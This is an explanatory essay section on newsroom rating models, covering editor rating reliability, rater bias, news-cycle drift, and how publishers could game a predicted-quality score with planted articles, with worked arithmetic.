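### When raters disagree

A model can only be as good as the ratings that it learns from. Mel and Noir measured how reliable their editors' average scores were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was 0.94 for in-depth analysis, 0.89 for cross-border relevance, 0.79 for diversity and 0.75 for the forward-looking approach. These are respectable numbers, but they apply to the average of a whole panel, and few newsrooms can assign a panel to every story. If the average of $k$ editors has reliability $r_k$, a single editor's score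 has

$$r_1=\frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)r_k}$$

If each average came from 20 editors, for instance, a single editor's reliability would be about 0.45 for in-depth analysis and only 0.13 for the forward-looking approach.

This limits how well a model can appear to do. Even a model that predicted the panel's true opinion perfectly would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.13}\approx0.36$ with one editor's scores for the forward-looking approach. Low agreement with the editor on duty is therefore weak evidence against a model. Random differences between editors largely cancel out when a model is trained on thousands of stories, so it can still learn a good deal from single ratings.

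Consistent differences between editors don't cancel out in the same way. If a generous editor rates most of the sports stories and a strict one most of the politics, the model will predict higher ratings for sport even if the stories are equally good. Subtracting each editor's average would fix this if stories went to editors at random, but would otherwise hide any real difference in quality between sport and politics. Having several editors rate some of the same stories avoids the problem.

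Spangher and colleagues also found that editors' choices are easier to predict when outlets agree. They trained models to predict from a press release whether the news outlets they tracked would cover it. The AUC was 0.58 when coverage by one outlet was enough and 0.71 when at least three outlets had to cover the release. One outlet's decision may depend on which staff are available, whereas a release that three outlets cover probably contains some news. However, the stricter rule left only 1,478 positive examples out of 32,789, and outlets also copy one another, so some of their decisions may not be independent.

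Averaging can also erase a legitimate disagreement. A story about a small Roma community may bring a new perspective to audiences in Finland but be familiar to audiences in Slovakia. The average of a Finnish and a Slovak editor's diversity scores would be wrong for both broadcasters, and a model trained on such averages could not show that the editors' scores differed.

### When the news changes

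Editors may apply the same criteria for years, but the stories that meet them change every week. For example, nothing in the ratings from 2019 would have trained a model to give a high rating to a story about a few pneumonia cases in Wuhan at the end of that year.

Spangher and colleagues found this problem when checking their homepage data. In some early tests, the same headlines could appear in both the training and test data, and a model scored 0.86, compared with a cleaner estimate of 0.75. They concluded that the model had been learning the news cycle. Knowing that every front page this week leads on a particular trial helps to predict this week's front pages, but doesn't help once the trial ends. A newsroom that tests a rating model on randomly chosen articles from the same months will therefore overestimate how well the model will do next month. It should train the model on earlier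 stories and test it on later ones, as Jung and An did with their headlines.

In the weighting example, suppose the predicted rating's correlation with editorial value falls from 0.6 to 0.4 because the news has changed. With the old weights, the average editorial value of the top 1% falls from 1.67 to 1.19, and recalculating the weights would raise it only to 1.22. Almost all of the loss comes from the worse ratings, so the newsroom needs new ratings from its editors more than a new formula. Engagement data is updated with every click, so an automatic system that recalculated the weights each week would shift towards engagement whenever the ratings became outdated. In this example, engagement's weight would rise from a quarter of the total to about two fifths.

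### Optimising against the rating model

A predicted rating is another proxy, and selecting articles by it favours those the model overrates. Some errors are easy to exploit. Andersen's classifier counted a sentence saying a writer was not surprised by a verdict as an expression of surprise, so a publisher could raise its score for unexpectedness by using the word "surprised" in any sentence. A language model that gives high scores for analysis may also give them for paragraphs of confident background that a specialist would recognise as padding.

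Spangher and colleagues looked for a subtler loss. For each of many questions and story prompts, they collected answers, mostly written by AI, and ranked them with two models. The first model scored answers only on criteria the researchers could put into words. The second had also learned directly from texts and people's choices. The second model's top answer ranked near the 70th percentile on the stated criteria, while the first model's top answer ranked only near the 60th percentile under the second model. Choosing by explicit criteria seems to lose some of what people like but can't describe.

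No person judged these answers, so both models could be wrong, and the material wasn't news. Picking the best of about 20 answers is also mild selection pressure compared with years of publishers adapting to a feed. The result is still a reason for caution about a system like the Public Service Algorithm, which has four stated values and no term for the other qualities that make an editor notice a story.

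Deliberate exploitation could do much more damage. Return to the ranking that was best for editorial value, and replace 40 of the newsroom's 10,000 articles with pieces written to please the rating model. Their predicted rating is 3 standard deviations above average, their engagement is average, and editors would place them 1 below average. All 40 reach the top hundred. The other 60 places go to ordinary articles, which average 1.78 on editorial value, so the hundred together average

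$$\frac{60\times1.78-40\times1}{100}\approx0.67$$

They averaged 1.67 before the change. Ranking by engagement alone would still give about 0.80, because the new articles don't attract an unusual number of clicks. A remedy for clickbait would have left this newsroom worse off than ranking by clicks did.

Editors can find the damage easily if they rate top-ranked articles. If they rated ten articles a week from the top hundred, without seeing the model's scores, about four of the ten would be planted. As with clickbait, a random sample of 500 articles would include only about two planted ones.
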